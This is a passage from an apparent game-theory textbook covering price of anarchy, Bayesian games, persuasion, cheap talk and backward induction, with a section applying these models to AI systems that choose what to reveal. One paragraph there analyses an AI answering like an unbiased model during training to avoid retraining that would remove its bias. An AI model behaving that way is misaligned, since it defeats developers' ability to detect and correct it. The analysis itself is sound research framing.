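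Low regret alone is therefore weak evidence that agents are behaving sensibly. Multiplicative weights would not get stuck in this way, because each wasteful action loses weight relative to its plain counterpart in every round. No-swap-regret rules also avoid the problem, since a player who had wasted 0.1 on rock would regret not having played plain rock.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much players lose as a group by choosing separately. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost achievable by dictating every player's choice. A ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves this minimum.

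The simplest example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers, each a negligible part of the traffic, travel from one town to another. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the trip takes everyone an hour. A planner can minimize the average time, x² + (1 − x), by sending half the drivers along each road, which reduces it to 3/4 of an hour. The equilibrium is slower because each driver on the narrow road ignores the delay they impose on the others. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

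In a network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, a new road makes everyone's trip longer. Drivers can take a northern route, which starts with a narrow road and ends with a wide one, or a southern route, which starts wide and ends narrow. A wide road always takes one hour, while a narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. In equilibrium half the drivers take each route, and every trip takes ½ + 1 = 1.5 hours. Now add a link, which takes no time to cross, from the midpoint of the northern route to the midpoint of the southern one. A driver can then use both narrow roads, which at first takes ½ + ½ = 1 hour. But narrow roads are never slower than wide ones, so eventually everyone uses both narrow roads, and the trip takes two hours. No driver can gain by going back, since either old route now takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours as well. The best possible average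 is still 1.5 hours, so the link has raised the price of anarchy from 1 to 4/3.

Both networks are congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973. Each player picks from the combinations of resources, such as roads or servers, available to it, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. With finitely many players, such a game always has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The proof adds the players to each resource one at a time and sums the cost each would face on arrival. When one player switches, this sum changes by exactly the change in that player's own cost. If players keep switching, one at a time, whenever they can lower their own cost, the sum keeps falling. There are finitely many outcomes, so the switching must stop at one where no player can lower its cost.

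When costs rise linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 with infinitely many negligible players and at most 5/2 with finitely many, regardless of the network's size. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example that reaches 5/2. Players 0, 1 and 2 share servers u₀, u₁, u₂, v₀, v₁ and v₂, and each server's cost to each user is half its number of users. Player i can use either uᵢ and vᵢ, or uᵢ₊₁, vᵢ₊₁ and vᵢ₊₂, with subscripts taken modulo 3.

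If all three choose their pair, nobody shares and each player's cost is 1. If all three choose their triple, every u has one user and every v has two, so each player's cost is ½ + 1 + 1 = 2.5. If one player then switches back to its pair, it becomes the second user of a u and the third user of a v, and its cost is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Switching doesn't lower its cost, so the worse outcome is an equilibrium.

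### Roughgarden's smoothness argument

These bounds would matter little if they held only at equilibrium, since players may never get there. Roughgarden showed that many of them hold for any no-regret play. Write C(s) for the total cost of outcome s and Cᵢ(s) for player i's share. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

Here s is what the players are doing and s* is the best outcome for the group. The left side adds up each player's cost if it alone switched to its part in s*. If s is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains from that switch, so C(s) is at most the left side and therefore at most λC(s*) + μC(s). Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*) when μ < 1.

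For linear costs, consider a resource whose cost to each user equals the number of users, with z users now and y in the best outcome. If any one of those y players switched to it alone, it would have at most z + 1 users, so their costs would total at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers, this is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². This gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and a ratio of 5/3 ÷ 2/3 = 5/2. With infinitely many negligible players, one more user makes no difference, so the bound becomes yz, which is never more than y² + z²/4. This gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and a ratio of 4/3.

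The argument uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to conclude that no player would gain by switching to its strategy in s*. That strategy is fixed, and a player without regret does at least as well on average as it would with any fixed strategy, so the same steps apply to the average over many rounds. If the players still have a little regret, the bound loosens by their combined regret per round divided by 1 − μ. The bound holds even if the players use different learning rules and play never converges. It also covers every coarse correlated equilibrium, including those in which players use dominated actions.

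Roughgarden proved that this generality does not weaken the worst-case bound in congestion games, because for any given set of cost functions, no smaller bound holds even for Nash equilibria in which no player randomizes. The method also works for some auctions. Suppose bidders compete for several goods at once, each good goes to its highest bidder at the second-highest bid, and extra goods are worth less to a bidder the more it has. If no bidder's total bid for any set of goods exceeds what the set is worth to that bidder, no-regret bidding achieves on average at least half of the highest possible total value.

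Some games need proofs that don't use smoothness. When finitely many players each choose one of several parallel roads with linear costs, equilibria in which no player randomizes cost at most 4/3 of the optimum. A smoothness argument could not establish this bound, because it would also apply to mixed equilibria, which can cost more. In games where players build a network by choosing their own links, the smoothness condition fails completely, because one player switching alone to its part in the best network may leave the network disconnected, at infinite cost.

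### Worst cases and the choice of welfare measure

The price of anarchy describes a game's worst equilibrium, and a bound such as 5/2 describes the worst game of its kind as well. In the example with six servers, the outcome with the lowest cost for every player is also an equilibrium, so players who started there would stay. The bound is therefore a useful guarantee but a poor forecast of how much worse than the best outcome play will be. It also depends on costs being linear. If Pigou's narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it is fast until it is nearly full, drivers still take an hour at equilibrium, but the best average falls to 0.28 hours, which raises the ratio to 3.5.

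Adding the same fixed cost to every trip also lowers the ratio without reducing the waste. If every trip in Pigou's example began with an extra ten-hour drive, selfish choices would still waste a quarter of an hour per driver, but the price of anarchy would fall from 4/3 to 11/10.75, or about 1.02. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities allow this kind of shift, and they provide no basis for adding different players' payoffs together. The price of anarchy therefore requires costs with a natural zero and a common unit, such as hours or money, and an analyst has to justify counting everyone's hours equally.

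Adding up the players' costs also ignores how those costs are distributed. The planner's solution to Pigou's problem gives half the drivers a 30-minute trip and leaves the rest with the same hour as before. The planner can't shorten the longest trip, so the price of anarchy by that measure is 1. In Braess's network, the longest trip does grow, from 1.5 hours to 2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, who began the study of the price of anarchy, measured the longest completion time among machines sharing a set of jobs. Smoothness arguments don't cover that measure, and its worst-case ratio depends on the kind of equilibrium.

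## Private information and persuasion

In most of the games so far, players know one another's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, because that belief affects firm 2's price. The same reasoning applies to what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with such games.

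### Types and Bayesian Nash equilibrium

Harsanyi put everything a player privately knows into its type, which covers both its payoffs and its beliefs about the other players. He then turned the problem into a single game that opens with a chance move, a lottery that assigns a type to every player. All the players know the lottery's probabilities, which form the common prior, but each sees only its own type, as in a card game where players see only their own hands. The modeler no longer has to list the layers of beliefs about beliefs, because a firm's type determines how likely it thinks each type of rival is, and each type of rival has its own beliefs in turn.

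The method also covers uncertainty about what a rival can do. If a firm doesn't know whether its rival can build a second factory, the analyst can assume that the rival can, but give one of the rival's types such a low payoff for building that this type never would.

A strategy now specifies an action for every type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best response, given its beliefs about the others' types and given their strategies. Formally, for every player i and type tᵢ, the action sᵢ(tᵢ) maximizes

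E[uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) | tᵢ]

over the actions aᵢ, where t lists everyone's types.

Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each knows what the item is worth to itself, and believes that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the other bidder always bids half its value, a bid of b (up to 1/2) wins when the other's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. A bidder with value v therefore expects

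2b(v − b),

which is highest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is thus a best response to a rival who does the same, and the two strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and expects 0.32. It could make sure of winning by bidding 0.5, but would then gain only 0.3.

### Mixed strategies without randomizing

Types also help explain mixed strategies. According to Aumann, Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private differences in payoffs can replace the coin toss in a mixed equilibrium such as the one in Chicken.

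Suppose each driver gets a small thrill e from daring, which only that driver knows and which is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. If the other driver dares with probability q, daring pays 1 − 3q + e more than yielding, so a driver dares when e is above 3q − 1. The share of drivers with a thrill that high must equal q, which gives q = 0.344 and a cutoff of about 0.031. Every driver makes a definite choice and, except exactly at the cutoff, strictly prefers it, but the choice looks random to an opponent who can't see e. As the range of thrills shrinks towards zero, q approaches 1/3, the probability of daring in the mixed equilibrium.

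This procedure, called purification, doesn't narrow down the set of equilibria. The two in which one driver always dares and the other always yields remain equilibria when the small thrills are added. In the global games discussed earlier, by contrast, the hunters were uncertain about a payoff they shared, and that uncertainty eliminated all but one equilibrium.

### Whether players share a prior

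Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that a single space of Harsanyi's types can represent every coherent hierarchy of beliefs about a given set of possible games, under mild technical conditions. A hierarchy is coherent if its higher layers agree with its lower ones and the player knows its own beliefs. Each type in this space is a probability distribution over the possible games and the other players' types. The space is enormous even if there are only two possible games, but they also showed that a finite model can approximate it as closely as one likes.

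The common prior is a further assumption, and many coherent belief hierarchies do not satisfy it. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games*, it requires a single distribution π such that each type's beliefs satisfy pᵢ(·|tᵢ) = π(·|tᵢ).

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann credited Harsanyi with the argument that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann later defended this view by contrasting probabilities with tastes. It makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be, but people ask experts for probabilities and criticize one another for wishful thinking. He saw no rational basis for disagreement between people who have always received the same information.

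Aumann also had a practical reason for assuming a common prior, which is that the theory predicts much less without one. He gave a zero-sum game in which each player has a single best security strategy, so rational players should get payoffs of 1 and −1. If their priors can differ, both players can ignore those strategies and each expect to win 3. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the conclusion that anything can happen once priors differ. Part III of Harsanyi's work (1968) recommends assuming a common prior unless the situation gives special reasons not to, and extends the theory to games without one.

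By Aumann's 1976 theorem, people with a common prior can't openly disagree about probabilities. Critics of the common prior assumption object that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, called this perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (reprinted 2023), the economist Faruk Gul raised a more basic objection. If the model's states describe only what the players now believe about each other, there was never an earlier stage at which they held a prior, so it is unclear what a common prior would mean.

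Bonanno and Nehring (1996) replied in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* with an interpretation of the assumption that requires no earlier stage. They used an example from Gul, which is roughly this. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Whatever the weather, Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to hold either opinion. All of this is common knowledge. No common prior fits these beliefs. Ann's beliefs imply that Bob's opinion is unrelated to the weather, and under a common prior his two possible opinions would then have to be the same.

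Now consider a ticket whose payout depends on the weather and on Bob's opinion:

| Ticket payout, in cents | Bob gives rain 0.4 | Bob gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| No rain | 20 | 2 |

Ann expects the ticket to pay 11 cents whether or not it is raining, and Bob expects it to pay 12 cents whichever opinion he holds. Ann would sell it to Bob for 11.5 cents, and both would expect to gain, even though each knows what the other expects. For two people, having a common prior essentially means that no such ticket exists. This result answers Gul's complaint that the common prior assumption has no meaning, but not Morris's complaint that it is often false.

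Two copies of one language model with different prompts come close to Harsanyi's setup, in which players share a common prior and then receive private information. The shared weights could serve as the prior and the prompts as the private information, though the copies would still have to update by Bayes' rule. Separately trained models fit this setup less well. An analyst could treat their training data as private information, but would then have to specify what the models believed before training, and it is hard to say what an untrained network believes.

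Models trained on overlapping data can still disagree. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) examines the common claim that enough shared experience removes disagreement, and distinguishes it from earlier results about people who are certain how to interpret the evidence. If one model treats a website as right 80% of the time and another treats it as wrong 80% of the time, the same article moves their beliefs in opposite directions.

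Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. If two AI agents agree that their priors differ only because their developers shuffled the training data differently, neither has much reason to favor its own. Agents from rival developers could more easily disagree about whose training was better.

### Persuasion

A player can also influence others by controlling what they learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prior probability that a defendant is guilty is 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Before learning anything about the case, the prosecutor commits to an investigation, which is a rule for how often guilty defendants will be accused and how often innocent ones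 will be. The judge knows the rule and sees the result.

With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor's best policy is to accuse every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, knowing that the other half are innocent. A judge who considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad gains nothing from this investigation, because 30% of the verdicts are wrong, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone.

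The prosecutor's main constraint is that the judge's beliefs must average to the prior. Here the judge's probability of guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In general, if a policy produces belief μₛ with probability τₛ, and the prior is μ₀, then

Σₛ τₛμₛ = μ₀.

Conversely, for any distribution of beliefs whose average equals the prior, some policy produces it. The sender can therefore choose among these distributions directly, and a graph shows which is best. Let v(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief μ. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The sender's best payoff is the height at the prior of the concave envelope of v, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above v and whose slope never increases. For the prosecutor, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5 and is flat afterwards.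 At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The ends of the rising segment, 0 and 0.5, are the beliefs that the best policy produces. When the prior is 0.5 or more, v and the envelope coincide, and the prosecutor gains nothing by investigating.

Commitment is essential here, as it was for the leader in a Stackelberg game. A prosecutor who could change the report afterwards would accuse every defendant, so the judge would ignore the reports.

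### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

In cheap talk, the sender learns the facts first and can then say anything without directly affecting its own payoff. The prosecutor would always send whichever message led to a conviction, so no message could persuade the judge, and the conviction rate would be 0%. Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the sender sees a number ω, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the receiver chooses an action a. The receiver wants a to equal ω, and the sender wants it to equal ω + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and its ideal action.

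If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would exaggerate. In equilibrium, therefore, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains ω, and the receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval. A sender at the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one before. With b = 0.12, at most two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, with midpoints 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between them. The maximum number of intervals is

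⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

which is 7 when b is 0.01. Once b reaches 1/4, only one interval fits and talk reveals nothing. An equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message exists for any b.

In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold evidence but can't fake it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) distinguishes disclosure from cheap talk by the messages available to the sender, which depend on the truth in disclosure but are the same for every type in cheap talk. If the prosecutor can prove guilt whenever it exists, the judge takes silence as a sign of innocence, so the conviction rate equals the share of defendants who are guilty, 30%.

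The same logic applies when there are many types. Suppose a seller's product has a quality between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, so sellers with quality above 0.5 would disclose it. Buyers would then pay silent sellers only 0.25, more sellers would disclose, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost of disclosure can stop it, but only if the cost is large enough that some sellers would rather stay silent even if buyers then assumed the worst about them. In this example the worst quality is worth 0, so even a cost of 0.1 is enough, and sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent.

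Richer kinds of evidence let senders group types more selectively. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) finds that, when the sender's preferences don't depend on its type, even a very rich set of verifiable messages gives the sender a payoff no higher than the concave envelope.

Information design extends persuasion to several receivers, with a designer who chooses what each of them learns. Its main solution concept is Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's Bayes correlated equilibrium, which adds an unknown state to correlated equilibrium. The distribution is over both states and actions. It must match the prior over states, and each player, given its type, must want to follow its recommendation. An analyst who doesn't know what the players have learned can use this concept to find every outcome that some information could produce. In the prosecutor's case, the conviction rate could be anything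 from 0% to 60%.

### AI systems that choose what to reveal

UK AISI wants researchers to use these models to predict what information AI systems will reveal as they become more strategic. It asks, among other things, whether people who know that an AI is trying to mislead them can get it to reveal more, for example by limiting the form of its messages. This might work as it does in the courtroom example, where a prosecutor reveals everything if they can only present proof or stay silent, but not if they can design the investigation.

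In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender's bias b is fixed and the receiver knows it, whereas the agenda assumes that training can change an AI's payoffs. If developers retrain an AI whenever its answers reveal a bias, an AI whose current payoffs favor keeping that bias has a reason to answer as an unbiased one would. Accurate answers during training would then be weak evidence of how it will answer when it no longer expects retraining.

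It isn't obvious whether cheap talk or persuasion better describes advice from a language model. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses cheap talk because a language model gives its advice after seeing the facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. But a developer who releases a model with fixed weights has in effect committed to a policy, and users can learn about it by testing the model, so persuasion may fit that developer better.

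Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game and measured how much their messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). When the sender's bias b was 0.12, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximize payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. The models typically reported ω + b, the true number plus the bias.

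This falls short of honesty, since a receiver who took the number at face value would choose exactly what the sender wanted. But the receiver in the study was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, and it learned to subtract the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, the sender loses b² by revealing everything and more by using the equilibrium intervals. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit the sender. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts.

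When the prompt gave the equilibrium number of intervals, 20% to 99% of messages from the four reasoning models contained a correct interval, compared with almost none from the other four models. The reasoning models may have recalled the formula rather than derived it. When the prompt gave an impossible number instead, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it in 9% to 35% of messages, and the other models rarely did, if ever.

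Experiments on persuasion agree with the theory in some respects. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that the receiver's prior strongly affects how far its beliefs move, and that larger models' disclosure patterns come closer to the theory's predictions. *Information Bargaining* (2025) also reports results consistent with its predictions across 87 settings. But it first tested five models on 62 settings with known theoretical answers and kept only the two whose answers matched well enough, so its results are weak evidence of how a typical model behaves.

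## Games played in sequence and the limits of backward induction

The leader in a Stackelberg game and the prosecutor in the persuasion example both gain because they can bind themselves in advance. A player who can't may still announce a later move, but the others have to judge whether it will want to carry out that move when the time comes. A payoff table doesn't show this problem because it lists complete plans without the order of moves.

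### Trees, information sets and subgames

The extensive form represents a game as a tree. Each decision point is a node that belongs to a player or to chance, and the branches leaving it are the possible moves. Every path through the tree ends in a payoff for each player. An information set is a group of nodes that the player moving can't tell apart, so the player has to choose the same action at all of them. A strategy specifies an action for each of a player's information sets, including those that the player's own earlier moves rule out.

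Suppose the row player in Matching Pennies shows its coin first. If the column player sees that coin before choosing, the column player has two information sets and four strategies, one of which (always show the opposite side) wins every time. If the column player doesn't see the coin, its two decision nodes form a single information set and the tree represents the original game.

A subgame consists of a decision node that is alone in its information set and all the nodes that follow it, provided that no information set lies partly inside the subgame and partly outside. In a game with perfect information, such as chess, every information set has one node, so every decision node starts a subgame.

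### Empty threats

A firm is deciding whether to enter a town where an incumbent has the only store. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war.

| Entry game | Share | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stay out | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant does best to stay out, and if the entrant stays out, the plan doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff. "Stay out" and "fight" therefore form a Nash equilibrium, as do "enter" and "share". But the threat to fight is not credible, because once the entrant has entered, the incumbent gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting.

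In 1965 Selten proposed a stricter concept, now called subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Backward induction finds such equilibria in finite games with perfect information. It starts at a node where every move ends the game, replaces that node with the payoffs from the player's best move there, and repeats until only the first node is left. In the entry game, the incumbent would share after entry, so the entrant enters.

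Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, prove that the different ways of breaking ties in backward induction produce exactly the subgame perfect equilibria. Requiring subgame perfection can rule out many Nash equilibria. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects, and both get nothing if the proposal is rejected. Every possible division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, but in the subgame perfect equilibria the proposer keeps 100 or 99. Human proposers often keep less than that.

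### Three paradoxes

Selten himself found a case where the procedure seems to give bad advice. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces a different potential entrant in each, one after another, with the payoffs above. In the last town it has no reputation left to protect, so it shares. Fighting in the 19th town therefore can't deter the last entrant, so it shares there too, and so on back to the first. All 20 firms enter and the chain earns 40. If it fought the first five and scared off the other fifteen, it would earn 75. Selten accepted the logic but wrote that in the store's place he would fight. (The section on repeated games covers reputation, the best-known way out.)

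The same reasoning applies to 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players defect in the last round whatever has happened, so cooperating in round 99 earns no later reward, and they defect then too. The same holds for each earlier round, back to the first. Each player ends up with a total payoff of 100, instead of the 300 they would each get if both always cooperated.

In the centipede game, Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue. Ann has the odd-numbered moves. These are the payoffs in the version that Apt and Simon use:

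| Centipede | Stop at 1 | Stop at 2 | Stop at 3 | Stop at 4 | Stop at 5 | Stop at 6 | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

By backward induction, Ann stops at once and gets 1, although both players would get at least 3 if they reached move 5. Using Nash equilibrium instead doesn't change the prediction in the centipede game or the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because every Nash equilibrium in these games has the same outcome as backward induction.

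### What a surprising move does to the argument

The argument for stopping has several premises:

1. At move 6, Bob is rational, so he takes 6 rather than 5.
2. At move 5, Ann is rational and expects Bob to be, so she takes 5 rather than 4.
3. At move 4, Bob is rational, expects Ann to be, and thinks that she expects it of him, so he takes 4 rather than 3.
4. Moves 3, 2 and 1 work the same way, each with one more layer of expectations.

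The first premise is hard to dispute because it concerns only Bob's own choice. The others describe what players believe at moves they never reach if the argument is right. Dekel and Gul explain in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that the argument assumes Bob will still be certain that Ann is rational if he reaches move 2, even though that assumption implied he would never get there.

Suppose Bob does revise his opinion and thinks Ann will continue again at move 3 with probability p. If he continues, planning to stop at move 4, he expects 4p + (1 − p), which is more than the 2 he gets by stopping now if p is above 1/3. If Ann thought there was more than a 1/3 chance that Bob would continue, she expected more than 1 from continuing and then stopping at move 3, so her move was rational. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) shows that rationality cannot remain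 common belief throughout every play of a game like this, and concludes that departing from subgame perfection can be rational even if rationality is common belief at the start.

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, nevertheless proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games with perfect information. The theorem assumes that players are rational at all their nodes, even those they know play won't reach. Critics attacked that assumption, and Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that the result holds without it in the centipede game. It is enough that, when play starts, the players have common knowledge that each will choose rationally at the nodes play actually reaches. Suppose the latest move that play could reach under this weaker assumption is move 5. When Bob continued at move 4, he knew that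 play would end at move 5 and pay him 3, while stopping would have paid him 4. Continuing was therefore irrational, so play can't reach move 5. The same argument excludes every move but the first.

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, accepts that theorems of this kind are valid but doubts that they matter. A rational player is kept from deviating by its estimate of what would happen if it did, and the other players would be foolish to ignore the evidence that a deviation gives them. A theory that doesn't cover what follows a deviation therefore can't establish that staying on the path is rational. He points to a Nash equilibrium in which the first player stops at once but the second would have continued with probability 1/3. With the payoffs above, Ann would then expect 3 × 1/3 = 1 from continuing, so she has no positive reason to stop.

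Much of the disagreement is about what "if this node were reached" means. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) gives a model in which Aumann's theorem and a contrary result by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker are both true, under different readings of that phrase. Dekel and Gul report that if players are certain of one another's rationality only at the start, and may change their minds after a surprise, the assumption justifies only one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies followed by iterated deletion of strictly dominated ones. In the table above, this removes only the plans in which a player continues at its own last move, so play can end anywhere from move 1 to move 5. Aumann's theorem is sound, but it doesn't determine what Bob should do if he reaches move 2.

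### What people do

Experiments with the centipede game have mostly gone against backward induction. In McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), pairs of players took turns deciding whether to take the larger part of a growing pile of money. Only about 5% took it at the first move. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players suspect a small chance that the opponent is an altruist. In the equilibrium of that game, they randomize in the early rounds and become more likely to take the money as the pile grows. (The section on mistakes covers a model that explains the same behaviour by errors.)

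Experiments disagree on whether chess players, who are practiced at reasoning backward, follow backward induction in the centipede game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped immediately, including every Grandmaster. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, closely followed that design at two American tournaments. Stopping at the first move gave $4 to the player who stopped and $1 to the other, and the total doubled with every pass. First movers stopped immediately in only 3.9% of 102 games, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did.

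Levitt and colleagues also had the players race to 100, which tests backward reasoning without depending on players' beliefs about their opponents. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who reaches 90 can force a win, as can one who reaches 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can secure the win by making the total 10. In 57% of pairs, someone took control at 10. When the range was 1 to 10 and the winning first move was 1, only 13% found it. Fifteen people played both versions without an error. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed.

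Their passing was therefore not a failure to reason backward. It also paid well, since first movers who passed won $44.85 on average. But 37% of the players who reached the last move passed there too, which cost them $64 for certain, and no belief about the opponent can justify that. Some of them evidently cared about the other player's winnings or about returning a favour. One Grandmaster explained that he would continue because the other man was his friend. His payoffs therefore differed from the dollar amounts, and the game he was playing was not a centipede game. His choice is evidence against predicting behaviour from the dollar amounts, not against the theory of rational play.

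None of this explains the gap between 69% and 3.9%. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often agree to draws or split prizes, but the players in the earlier study were also tournament players. Beliefs about the opponent seem to matter, since students in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory sessions reached the backward-induction outcome about ten times as often against chess players as against one another. The way choices are elicited may also matter, because asking people for a complete strategy in advance can distort what they choose. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore compared six centipede games under three elicitation methods.

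### When there are too few subgames

Subgame perfection can fail to rule out empty threats when players have imperfect information. Suppose that the town's market is weak with probability 0.1, and that neither firm knows whether it is. In a weak market, a price war quickly ruins the entrant and gives the incumbent a payoff of 3. All other payoffs stay the same. No decision node after the start is alone in its information set, so the only subgame is the whole game, and subgame perfection no longer rules out the incumbent's threat to fight. The threat is still empty, because fighting has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, while sharing gives 2. Three refinements of Nash equilibrium deal with such cases.

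Perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives the player at each information set a belief, which assigns a probability to each node in the set. From each information set onward, the player's strategy must be a best response given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If the entrant stays out, entry has probability zero and the rule doesn't apply. In the weakest version of the equilibrium, the incumbent may then believe with certainty that any market someone enters is weak. Fighting would have a payoff of 3 under that belief, so the threat to fight can still be part of an equilibrium. Stricter versions exclude such beliefs.

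Sequential equilibrium, which the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982, further restricts beliefs at unreached information sets. These beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives for strategies that play every action with positive probability and converge to the equilibrium. If the entrant enters by accident with probability ε, that probability is the same in both kinds of market, because the entrant can't tell them apart. The incumbent's belief that the market is weak is therefore 0.1ε/ε = 0.1, however small ε is. Given this belief, the incumbent shares, and the entrant enters.

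Selten introduced trembling-hand perfection in his 1975 paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he also renamed his earlier concept "subgame perfect". A strategy profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of profiles that use every action with positive probability, and if each player's choice at each information set is a best response to those profiles as well as to their limit. This also rules out the empty threat. It differs from sequential equilibrium if the entrant's payoff for staying out is raised from 1 to 2. Entering also pays 2 when the incumbent shares, so each choice is part of a sequential equilibrium. But if the incumbent might fight by mistake, entering pays slightly less than 2, so only staying out is trembling-hand perfect.

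The difference depends on an exact tie and would disappear if the payoff from staying out were 1.9 or 2.1. Pimienta and Shen confirm in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that the two concepts coincide in generic games, meaning all games except special cases like this one.

Selten assumes that trembles are independent from one information set to the next, which is the premise the centipede argument lacked. If Bob interprets Ann's first move as a slip that doesn't predict her next one, he should stop at move 2.

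### Beer and quiche

In a signaling game, a player with private information acts first, and another player sees the action and responds. Unlike a message in cheap talk, the action can directly lower the first player's payoff, by an amount that depends on the private information. The standard example, from In-Koo Cho and Kreps in 1987, concerns a stranger at breakfast. He is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only he knows which. He prefers beer if he is strong and quiche if he is weak. A bully sees what he orders and decides whether to fight him. The stranger gets 1 for having the breakfast he prefers, plus 2 if the bully leaves him alone. The bully gets 1 for fighting a weak stranger or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

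In one equilibrium, both types drink beer. The bully learns nothing from the order and leaves strangers who drink beer alone, since 90% of strangers are strong, but would fight anyone who ordered quiche. The strong type gets 3 and the weak type gets 2. A weak stranger who switched to quiche would get the breakfast he prefers but would be fought, for a payoff of 1.

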